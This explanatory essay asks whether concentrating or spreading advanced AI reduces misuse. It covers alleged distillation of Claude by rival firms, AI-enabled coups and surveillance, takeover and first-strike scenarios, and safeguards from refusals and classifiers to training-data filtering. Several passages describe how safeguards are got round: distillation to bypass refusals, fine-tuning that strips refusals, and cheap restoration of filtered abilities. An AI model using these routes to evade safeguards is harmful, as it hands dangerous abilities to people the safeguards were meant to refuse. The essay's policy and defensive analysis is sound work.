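Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some customers' requests to Claude in secret, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, and used exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It says that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude, that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company to collect transcripts.

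These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in making them. Copying a rival's product also counts as misuse here only if it serves some serious harm. It matters because the original's safeguards don't carry over, so a copy can give dangerous abilities to people whom the original would have refused. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can gain abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

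According to Anthropic, researchers at Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model, using Claude mainly to grade the results. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which came to lead Epoch AI's cyber index among open-weight models. The accusation doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation. If much of it did, one company's closed model helped produce a model that anyone can download.

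A sole holder could prevent this kind of copying by not selling access to its model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But without that access, outsiders could not benefit from the sole holder's model or check what its owner was doing with it.

### Coups and repression among many holders

Suppose a dozen governments have AI of about the same quality, so that none can conquer the others. A small group could still carry out an AI-enabled coup in any one of these countries, and the rival governments would probably not step in.

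More separate states also mean more chances for a coup to succeed somewhere. If each of twenty governments had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of falling to an AI-enabled coup, the chance of at least one falling within ten years would be about 87 per cent. A single world government with the same yearly risk would have just under a 10 per cent chance of falling over the same period, but if it fell, everyone would live under those who had seized power.

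A government can use AI to repress its own people without a coup, while its rivals do the same to theirs. Anthropic reports that two Iranian units with no shared code or staff separately used Claude to solve the same problems with a state surveillance system. An Iranian unit also used Claude to review hundreds of thousands of social media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

The alleged distillation by Chinese companies also exposed some of what their customers were doing. Engineers building a system for a Chinese city's police made a tool that compares people's movements with police records, and thought they were using DeepSeek to do it. A user whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about one person, drawn from a video archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. He asked what he believed was Moonshot's Kimi model whether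 the person was behaving abnormally. Both the engineers and this user had chosen Chinese models, so they would still have had access to AI if every American company had refused them.

Some people can escape to another country, but exile is less safe when governments can cheaply watch people abroad. The probable Chinese contractor who approached informants in Syria looked for people whose families were still in Xinjiang, where the state could pressure those families.

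Rivalry also pushes governments to give AI military work before they have tested it properly. Imagine that two hostile states could each spend a year checking whether their military AI would refuse illegal orders. Both would be safer if both did the checks. But if only one did them, the other would have a military advantage for that year. Without an agreement that each can verify, both have a reason to deploy their AI immediately.

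An army also can't rely on keeping its technical lead while it runs those tests. The Russian espionage group described earlier stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design. Fear of such theft gives armies another reason to rush.

### Would a balance last?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, warns that if American intentions seem hostile, foreign powers will have "little choice but to race us". In 2024 he argued that many human-controlled AI systems might not coexist peacefully for long, even if each obeyed its owner.

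He argues that the people in charge of AI projects like power and will probably build systems that follow their orders. He doubts that any of them would use the first such system to stop everyone else from building one. If progress is gradual, they would have to sabotage rival projects and then set up elaborate monitoring, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. The systems would therefore spread, and each could design better versions of itself. Eventually an owner might tell one to hide, build its own factories, improve itself until it had a weapon nobody could counter, and attack. If the first to attack wins and the losers get no second chance, each owner has a reason to attack first.

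He hopes he is wrong. He thinks a handful of governments could survive such a standoff for a time, but not indefinitely unless their AI systems found new ways to cooperate. He hopes the first governments with such AI would see the danger, agree to stop its spread and share the benefits widely.

The number of holders matters greatly. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of launching an attack that ended the balance, the balance would have an even chance of lasting about 28 years with five holders and less than three years with fifty. This rate is invented, and a real one would change with the technology and the holders' relations.

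The argument has a tension because it assumes that stopping all rivals is too difficult early on but that defeating them all is feasible later. An attack can produce a winner only if one holder can disable the others, but in that case the first holder might have done so before the technology spread. Both assumptions can be true if the weapons improve in the meantime, or if an attack could succeed only with terrible consequences that most leaders would refuse to accept. In the second case, the argument requires both a decisive weapon and at least one holder willing to accept those consequences.

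It also assumes that attack has a large advantage over defense in almost every field, which is more plausible for biology than for software. An attacker who wants to rule afterwards needs a weapon that spares his own country, which makes a contagious pathogen a poor choice. The danger to his own country would not deter an attacker who only wanted destruction.

Mutual deterrence is the main reason to expect a balance to last. The nine nuclear-armed states have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Additional holders could even strengthen deterrence if they allied against any aggressor, who would then have to defeat them all at once. But deterrence fails if nobody can tell who attacked. A hidden factory is also harder to deter than a visible army, because rivals don't know they need to respond.

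Fast imitation can also keep a small lead from growing into a decisive one, because followers can copy published methods, hire a leader's employees, distil its models or steal its weights. But imitation gives more people advanced AI, and with it the chance to start a war. For a stable balance, the leading states would have to keep up with one another without the same abilities reaching everyone else, and theft and distillation make that hard to arrange.

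Imitation may also become too slow. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a follower who stays four months behind faces a leader about 1.26 times as capable. If AI takes over AI research and shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lag makes the leader 16 times as capable. A race can therefore look even until shortly before one side wins it. Axios reports that Anthropic already sees signs that its models' ability to do research is accelerating. But faster research could also help followers catch up, and shortages of chips or factories could slow everyone, so such a leap by the leader is far from certain.

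The winner might then use its lead to attack or block its rivals' projects. Several holders could also end the competition peacefully by agreeing to act together and stop anyone else from joining them. Either outcome would bring a multipolar world close to a unipolar one. A unipolar world can also become multipolar if a thief steals the sole holder's weights or its heirs divide its AI systems among themselves. A policy that is safe only under one structure could therefore fail when the structure changes.

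| What persists | Who does it | With one holder | With many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and spying through ordinary access | Customers | Banned customers have no equal alternative | Banned customers can try another provider |
| Abuse of privileged access | Employees, contractors, executives | Insiders may use AI that nobody else can match | More insiders, but others have comparable AI |
| Theft of weights | States, criminals, insiders | Every thief has the same target, and success ends the monopoly | Thieves can choose the weakest security |
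| Distillation to get round safeguards | Rival developers and states | Possible only if the holder gives outsiders access | Followers catch up faster and the abilities spread |
| Coups | Heads of state, company leaders, officers | A coup may decide who rules everyone | A coup takes one country, but more countries are at risk |
| Repression | Governments | Dissidents may have no refuge | Some can leave, though surveillance may follow them |
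| Attacks on rivals | Governments and other holders | The holder may attack to stop others catching up | Each holder may fear being attacked first |

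## Would fewer holders of advanced AI mean less misuse overall?

The number of holders affects who is likeliest to misuse advanced AI, how often, how much harm they can cause, and whether anyone could stop them or undo the damage:

| | One or a few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest serious misusers | Heads of government, company leaders, senior insiders | Terrorists, criminals and hostile states, as well as each country's own leaders |
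| Frequency | Attempts to seize power are rare, but one success may be enough; customers' crimes continue | Small harms every day, and a chance of catastrophe that grows with each capable actor |
| Largest harm | A worldwide dictatorship | An engineered pandemic or a war that devastates civilisation |
| Warning time | Possibly none, if the plotters work inside a secret project | Perhaps four to seven months before open-weight models match a dangerous closed one, but little before a particular attack |
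| Reversibility | Poor once the ruler no longer needs other people | Survivors can rebuild, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Who could stop it | Colleagues, courts and soldiers, while the ruler still needs them; rival states, if they are close behind | Police, AI companies, health services and other holders with defensive AI |

Having fewer holders would reduce everyday crime the least, because criminals could still be customers of a sole provider. The main benefit would be that fewer people could use the best AI without limits, which matters most for rare attacks that could kill enormous numbers of people.

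The worst outcomes are hard to compare because they are bad in different ways. For people alive today, a pandemic that killed a billion of them would be worse than most dictatorships. But the survivors could rebuild, whereas a dictatorship that relied on AI might last for thousands of years and rule far more people than are alive now. Someone who gives great weight to future generations therefore has more reason to fear the dictatorship than the pandemic, unless the pandemic could kill everyone.

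Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason to start with few holders and add more once defences are ready. However, the existing holders would decide when defences were ready, and they might put off adding others to protect their own position.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows why the safest number of holders may be neither one nor very many. Let *k* be the number of holders, and *p* the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophic attack in a given year, either deliberately or by letting a terrorist get hold of the weights. While the total is small, it is about *pk*, as in the earlier formula for many actors. Let *c* be the yearly chance that a sole holder seizes power permanently. Rival holders can expose or resist such an attempt, so the model assumes that ten holders cut the chance to a tenth, or to *c/k* in general. The yearly risk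 of either disaster is then about

*pk + c/k*.

An extra holder adds *p* to the first term and takes roughly *c/k²* off the second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which happens at

*k = √(c/p)*.

Say that *c* is 4 per cent. If *p* is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, the best number of holders is √400, or 20. If *p* is ten times larger, the best number is about 6:

| Holders | Yearly risk if *p* = 0.0001 | Yearly risk if *p* = 0.001 |
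|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% |

The safest number of holders therefore falls as weapons become easier to make, though it is seldom one. In this model, one holder is safer than two only if *p*, each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophic attack, is more than half of *c*. If *c* is 4 per cent, *p* would have to be above 2 per cent.

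The exact number of holders matters less than it might seem. With the smaller *p*, the risk would be 0.4 per cent with twenty holders and 0.5 per cent with either ten or forty. But halving both *p* and *c* would halve the risk without changing the number of holders.

The risk of misuse depends on who holds advanced AI as well as how many holders there are. A sixth government might add almost nothing to the risk of an attack if it is cautious, but might double it if it is reckless. The number of holders is an equally crude guide to how well they protect against abuse of power. Ten companies may offer little protection against a president who can give orders to all of them, and rivals can collude.

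The model also gives the two disasters equal weight. The best number of holders in the first example rises from 20 to 40 if a permanent dictatorship counts as four times as bad as an attack, and falls to 10 if the attack counts as four times as bad. Permanence also matters, because a country that survives an attack faces both risks again the next year, while a permanent seizure of power leaves no later chance to choose a better arrangement.

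### One Western project or several

The model holds *p* and *c* fixed, but merging several AI projects could change both, for instance by ending a race that makes them all careless. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the organisation calls a rough research note, examines how combining all Western AGI development into a single project would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

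Racing can increase misuse because it leaves developers less time to secure model weights and check AI systems for secret loyalties. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside a single project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies down. Rivalry has some benefits too, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

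Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If pooling the West's chips gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to delay the American one. A single project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

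It is also unclear whether a merger would make theft of the model weights less likely. A single project could draw on the government's best protection, but it would face more determined spies, who might start trying to get in before its defences were ready. A very large project might even be easier to get into than several small ones, because every extra employee and building gives an intruder another way in. Forethought expects a merger to protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

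Having a single Western AI project would clearly concentrate power, but its other effects have no clear direction. No other Western project would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could limit this concentration of power with a rule that lets many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But the project could try to get that rule changed, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

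Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would be bad on balance, because the concentration of power would be extreme and the benefits probably wouldn't make up for it. It says no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

Two of its assumptions are open to dispute. The first is that the US government could secure several projects well enough to prevent theft. The December 2026 report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3 is discouraging, although it describes what the companies have done so far and not what a government could make them do. The second is that the remaining dangers do not outweigh the risk of dictatorship. Forethought's paper puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is much higher, or who expects world-ending weapons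 to spread, might accept more concentration.

Forethought disputes the claim that a single AGI project is inevitable, which leads some people to favour planning for one. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the market and both cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. The government could get the AI it needs for national security through contracts, as it does with other military technology.

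Forethought thinks the difference between a well-designed single project and a badly designed one is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. The toy model supports this view, because lowering *p* and *c* reduces the risk more reliably than changing *k*. A Western merger would also leave China's projects in place, so the world would still have at least two holders, but Americans would live under a government with only one AGI project to control.

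### Misuse alongside war, lock-in and loss of control

An arrangement that reduces misuse may increase some other danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that has long warned about AI escaping human control. Their ratings are:

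| Scenario | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| US National Project: the US government races to control AI development worldwide | Low | High | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies continue with little regulation | High | Medium | Medium | High |
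| Threat of Sabotage: states slow each other's AI work by threatening to disrupt it | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project because a central authority could apply safeguards and keep the technology from terrorists. This rating depends on a narrow definition of misuse, which includes weapons of mass destruction but not a stable global dictatorship. They classify the dictatorship as lock-in, which they rate as a high risk in this scenario. If misuse includes taking power illegitimately, their ratings imply that the national project trades a lower risk of one kind of misuse for a higher risk of another.

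The light-touch scenario is the closest to the present. Barnett and Scher expect companies in this scenario to release highly capable models openly, which would greatly increase the danger from malicious actors. They doubt investing in defence would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. They also doubt the arrangement could last, since governments will want more control over AI as its military importance grows.

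Misuse can be low even with more than one holder of advanced AI. In the sabotage scenario, several states have advanced AI programmes, but each keeps the others from going too far. This requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. It works only while a state can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the project produces a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think this is plausible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

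Barnett and Scher favour the halt, which might last for decades. Nobody would hold the most dangerous AI, because nobody would have built it. The halt would delay AI's benefits and be difficult to carry out. Barnett and Scher also accept that someone could abuse its enforcement machinery to set up an authoritarian regime, though they think careful design and enforcement by several countries could reduce that risk.

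Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own analysis and don't include probabilities. They also regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and this is a large part of why they reject the other three scenarios. If AI reliably obeyed its owners, the last column would matter much less. The halt would still rate best on the other dangers, but the case for accepting its drawbacks would be weaker.

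### If cheap weapons of mass destruction are coming

The strongest argument for concentration is about timing. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that the longer governments let dangerous AI spread, the more intrusive they will have to be to control it. As long as training such a system takes an enormous data centre, inspectors only have to watch a limited number of large buildings. If the cost keeps falling until a small office can do it, they will have to watch small offices too, and eventually even that will fail, leaving a few people able to destroy the world.

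The essay predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalise the first laboratories that build superintelligence. The two governments could then agree to keep superintelligence from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The public could still use AI, but only after a central authority had removed or restricted its dangerous abilities. For example, a hospital might have a superhuman AI medical researcher that could invent drugs but not design a pathogen.

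The alternative is to spread defensive technology widely, but according to the essay, this is hopeless against some weapons. An attacker can look for something the defender has neglected, or repeat the same attack on a larger scale. Preparing for several pandemics at once costs far more than releasing a second pathogen at the same time as the first. A country could spend hundreds of billions on missile interceptors, and an enemy could still bring a bomb into a port near Washington in a shipping container. Measures that work against ordinary diseases might also fail against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

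If AI makes many new weapons possible, defence has to work against all of them. Suppose it makes ten possible, and society has a 90 per cent chance of being able to defend against each, independently of the others. The chance that society can defend against all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how someone can be optimistic about defending against each weapon and pessimistic about defending against the whole set.

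This argument holds only if such a weapon is possible, AI could design it, and a small group could build it. Nobody knows whether all three are true. If they are, it is hard to see how a world with thousands of holders could last, because a single attacker could destroy it.

The essay then makes a weaker argument, that life under a monopoly might be acceptable. Superintelligence would create so much wealth that a few generous members of the ruling group could support everyone else at little cost to themselves. Their colleagues could not easily stop them, because they would have terrible weapons too, as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the much stronger United States.

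A reader replied that North Korea is a good example of the opposite, because its weapons protect the regime and its citizens have nothing to threaten it with. The reader argues that ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that cheap offensive weapons are therefore good for them. This is a serious point about rifles, but it doesn't apply to pathogens, because a peasant could aim a rifle at his lord, while someone who releases a contagious virus threatens his neighbours at least as much as the government.

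### Would absolute power corrupt?

Seth Herd doubts that a balance between owners of obedient AI could last. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he agrees that wide access would require defence to beat attack in every field. He adds that the only other way to keep wide access safe is to watch everyone all the time, which would concentrate power in whoever did the watching anyway.

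Herd's more unusual claim is that secure power would make most rulers better people. He argues that past rulers feared rivals who might torture or kill them, needed other people's labour to get rich, and listened to advisers who flattered them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals, would lose almost nothing by being generous, and could get honest advice. Herd points out that many of the deaths under dictatorships came from famines caused by rulers' incompetence. He gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome if one person gained such power, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad one.

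Nobody has ever had secure and absolute power, so history can't confirm or refute the claim. Herd admits this and says he is very uncertain. In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a shorter debate he published with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, one reader objects that comfort often makes people complacent. The reader argues that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for, and never faced a challenge unless he requested one, probably wouldn't grow into a good adult. Another reader notes that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might try to control people's opinions for the same reason.

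Even if Herd's figures were right, whether to take the gamble would depend on the risk of leaving power divided. At the toy model's lowest risk of 0.4 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster would reach 10 per cent after about 26 years and about 33 per cent after a century. A single 10 per cent gamble would then look better than leaving power divided if the ruler ended all the other risks and nobody could lower the yearly figure, but both conditions are doubtful.

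Herd also prefers concentration partly because he fears that more holders would mean more chances for someone to build a superintelligence that obeys nobody, which is a separate danger from misuse. Without that concern, he writes, he would be undecided about whether spreading powerful AI or concentrating it is more dangerous. He doesn't apply his argument to today's models, and thinks open-weight ones probably make the world safer for now. He would prefer to slow down or pause development altogether.

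### What is wrong with a single holder?

Power may corrupt partly because it frees people from the pressures that make them behave well. Most of us depend on others who can criticise us, refuse to work with us or take their business elsewhere. Someone who controls the only advanced AI needs other people's approval much less. A project with that much power will also attract people who want the power for themselves.

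*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the struggle for control of such a project would favour ruthless people. So even if Herd is right about the average person, the winner may be more ruthless than average. Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power and counts this among the main risks of his proposal.

A sole holder could also do harm without meaning to. It might permanently impose values that much of humanity rejects, or stagnate as large institutions often do. A single accident or theft would affect the only system. The risk that rivals would attack first is greatest while a monopoly is being built, so a monopoly might be fairly safe once it exists but too dangerous to pursue.

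*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists seven dangers of a unipolar world and four of a multipolar one, including unchecked proliferation and constant instability. These counts don't show which risks are larger, and the essay acknowledges that the risks are hard to weigh against each other. It also notes that centralised rule has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide. This is evidence against trusting a sole holder, but no past society with divided power had to worry about a private citizen building a weapon that could kill millions.

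A single holder of advanced AI is open to a moral objection even if it governs well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if no one does, as with a slave whose master is kind. On this view, a project that could take over the world would wrong everyone else just by having that power, however generously it shared its profits. A coalition of many countries would be better than a single company, but only if their citizens had agreed to it and could oversee it, and that agreement would be hard to get during rapid change.

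Most of these objections are about going from several holders to one, while the argument from cheap weapons is mainly about going from several to thousands. Both can be right, in which case the safest number is small but greater than one, as in the toy model. A debate between Herd and cousin_it reached a similar point. Cousin_it argued against handing transformative AI to an elite, and Herd argued against giving everyone AI that could take over the world. Herd concluded that the two warnings were compatible and that "we should do neither".

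Cousin_it and Herd still disagree about which danger is more certain. Cousin_it argues that the world's defences improve along with its weapons, so it will keep getting harder for a small group to threaten everybody. He accepts that someone might invent a weapon with no defence, but considers the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain. Herd replies that a single weapon of that kind would be enough for a small group to threaten everybody.

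### Two writers who fear both

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats misuse by both small and large actors as a threat to civilisation. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. According to its abstract, the essay deals separately with small actors who might use such AI for biological and cyber weapons and with large actors who might use it to build a global totalitarian state.

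For the large actors, his remedies include strict export controls on chips, to limit which countries can build powerful AI, and legal limits on AI surveillance that would apply even to democracies. These remedies focus more on who holds powerful AI and what rules bind them than on how many hold it. He wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because heavy regulation can backfire and the risks may turn out smaller than he fears. But he sees a decent chance that stronger evidence of danger will eventually justify much more intervention.

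Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies have an obvious weakness, since Amodei runs one of the companies they are meant to restrain. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* objects that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home while he tries to protect democracies from autocracies abroad. Barnett and Scher base their national project partly on a scenario Amodei has described, and they rate the project a high risk for both war and lock-in.

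Amodei also thinks there is little time. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. In a later essay on policy, he warns that biological risks might soon arrive and names the balance of power as one of five areas that governments need to rethink.

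Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, is more worried about concentration. In July 2026 he published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which sorts the ways AI could go badly wrong into five overlapping groups. One is catastrophic misuse, meaning attacks with cyber, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are loss of control over AI, a few people taking power, a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He thinks the hot mess is the most likely explanation if the outcome is terrible.

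He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Companies neglect security partly because it takes programmers away from new features, and small organisations such as hospitals can't afford staff to install every update. Cheap AI labour would ease both problems. Attackers may still have an advantage at first if they adopt AI sooner.

Barak is less sure about biology. Many people may already be able to get the necessary materials and equipment, so a lack of information could be the main thing stopping attackers. He doesn't expect companies to be able to withhold that information forever, because open models are improving so quickly. He sees their restrictions as a way to gain time for better defences.

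Barak works for a company that sells AI to the public, so his suspicion of broad restrictions fits its commercial interests. His ranking of the five groups is also a personal guess, but his reason for it doesn't depend on his employer. He argues that several moderate failures can trigger one another, as in 1914, when one assassination led to war between tense alliances.

One of his scenarios moves from wide access to tight control. Job losses turn the public against AI, and a shortage of computing power means that only the richest clients get the best models. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the AI companies and the security agencies use them. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, and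 eventually one believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

In that scenario, the terrorists do far less harm than the two governments might do afterwards. Barak offers the scenario as a rough outline of one possibility among many. But restrictions on new models wouldn't require an attack, since, according to Leicht, American officials have already begun to limit access.

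## What reduces misuse when many people have access?

Suppose a man wants to start an epidemic and has a subscription to a good AI model. He needs useful advice, materials, a pathogen that works and a way to release it, and after that the disease still has to spread. At each step someone has a chance to stop him:

| Step | What could stop him | Does it still work if he runs an open-weight model? |
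|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | Trained refusals; filters on inputs and outputs | No |
| Coming back for more | Account monitoring, bans, warnings between companies | No |
| Getting a useful answer | A model that never learned the dangerous material | Partly |
| Buying materials | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Yes |
| Spreading the disease | Early detection, clean air, masks, vaccines | Yes |

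A hacker's project begins the same way but needs no materials, so the later defenses are patched software and, if that fails, good backups.

### Safeguards on hosted models

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can use several safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and block those with the highest scores. Shah and colleagues add that classifiers can analyze the model's internal activity as well as its words, and that staff can check some of the output by hand. If an account is flagged repeatedly, the company can restrict or ban it and warn other companies about the person behind it.

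Refusals and filters lower the chance that a harmful request succeeds, while monitoring and bans limit how many requests a person can make. Suppose the refusals, the filter on requests and the filter on answers each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of one another. One request in a thousand then gets through. Someone who can try a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but if the company bans them after twenty tries, the chance is 2 per cent.

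Real layers aren't independent, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model will often get past the filters too. If all three layers always failed together, one request in ten would succeed, and even the man with twenty tries would have an 88 per cent chance of an answer. These figures are invented, but they show why another similar filter may help less than it seems.

Anthropic's cases from 2026 show that these safeguards work some of the time, though some users got past a refusal or came back after a ban. The cases don't show what share of attempts each safeguard stops, because nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed. There is even less evidence on whether sharing threat information reduces misuse. Anthropic has passed its findings to other companies, but it is hard to tell how often a warning stopped someone from starting again elsewhere.

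A developer can test its safeguards before an attacker does. Shah and colleagues want testers to try to misuse the model. Because a real attacker might put in more effort, the testers would get advantages that the attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The developer can then argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the testers found it too hard to reach. Shah and colleagues say that testers can measure this difficulty, but admit that relating it to the overall risk needs more research.

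Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only remaining argument that the model is safe from misuse is that it lacks the ability to help someone cause harm. The filters and account checks run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere, and further training can remove the model's refusals.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to make open-weight models that lack the dangerous ability from the start by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. They reasoned that it would be hard to get a model to reveal what it had never learned. The researchers work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

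The filter had to use little computation, because training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents. An AI model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the full design, a small classifier then screened the rest for removal. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, including harmless papers.

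O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge about weapons. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

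It matters more whether the knowledge stays missing once other people have the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. A company can also weaken added safeguards by accident when it adapts a model to its own work, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge after training on unrelated text.

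O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, though a user who can find the information may not need the model much. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood every attack they tried. They also tried teaching models false biology, which worked no better than leaving the subject out.

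They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering would do little about most of the misuse that companies have reported. No developer could filter out the ability to hold a friendly conversation, which fraudsters need, or to write news, which propagandists need, and still have a product.

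A more precise filter does less damage to useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

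The effect grew with model size. This is encouraging because the best open-weight models are far larger than the ones tested, though nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

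Later evidence on how long filtering lasts is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering selectively weakened the modeling of viral proteins, but that someone with the right data could restore the lost ability for less than $100. They give a similar estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* models. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expected getting good data to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

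Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by actively suppressing the unwanted knowledge during training. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up on medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to a safeguard that costs $80 to undo, undoing it would cost $1,600. That might deter a bored teenager, but it would be unlikely to deter a terrorist group with funding. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and subjects.

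Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of a good open-weight model does it. If four companies filter and a fifth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, the man in the example will download that one. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Filtering therefore has experimental support in small models but little public evidence from large ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists tracking what people do with a model after its release as an unsolved problem.

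### Stopping the project outside the model

Measures outside the model work whichever model the attacker used, and even if he used none. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that limiting it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

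A biological attack takes more than advice from an AI, which leaves several places to intervene. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They want better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps in these controls.

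Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can screen orders before shipping. They can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening delays an honest virologist only a little, but it makes the man in the example explain himself. One careless supplier could still fill a dangerous order that the others refuse, which is a reason to make screening a legal duty. A check against known threats may also miss a new one. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening but don't give figures for how many dangerous orders it catches, so it is better to treat it as a sensible proposal than as a proven barrier.

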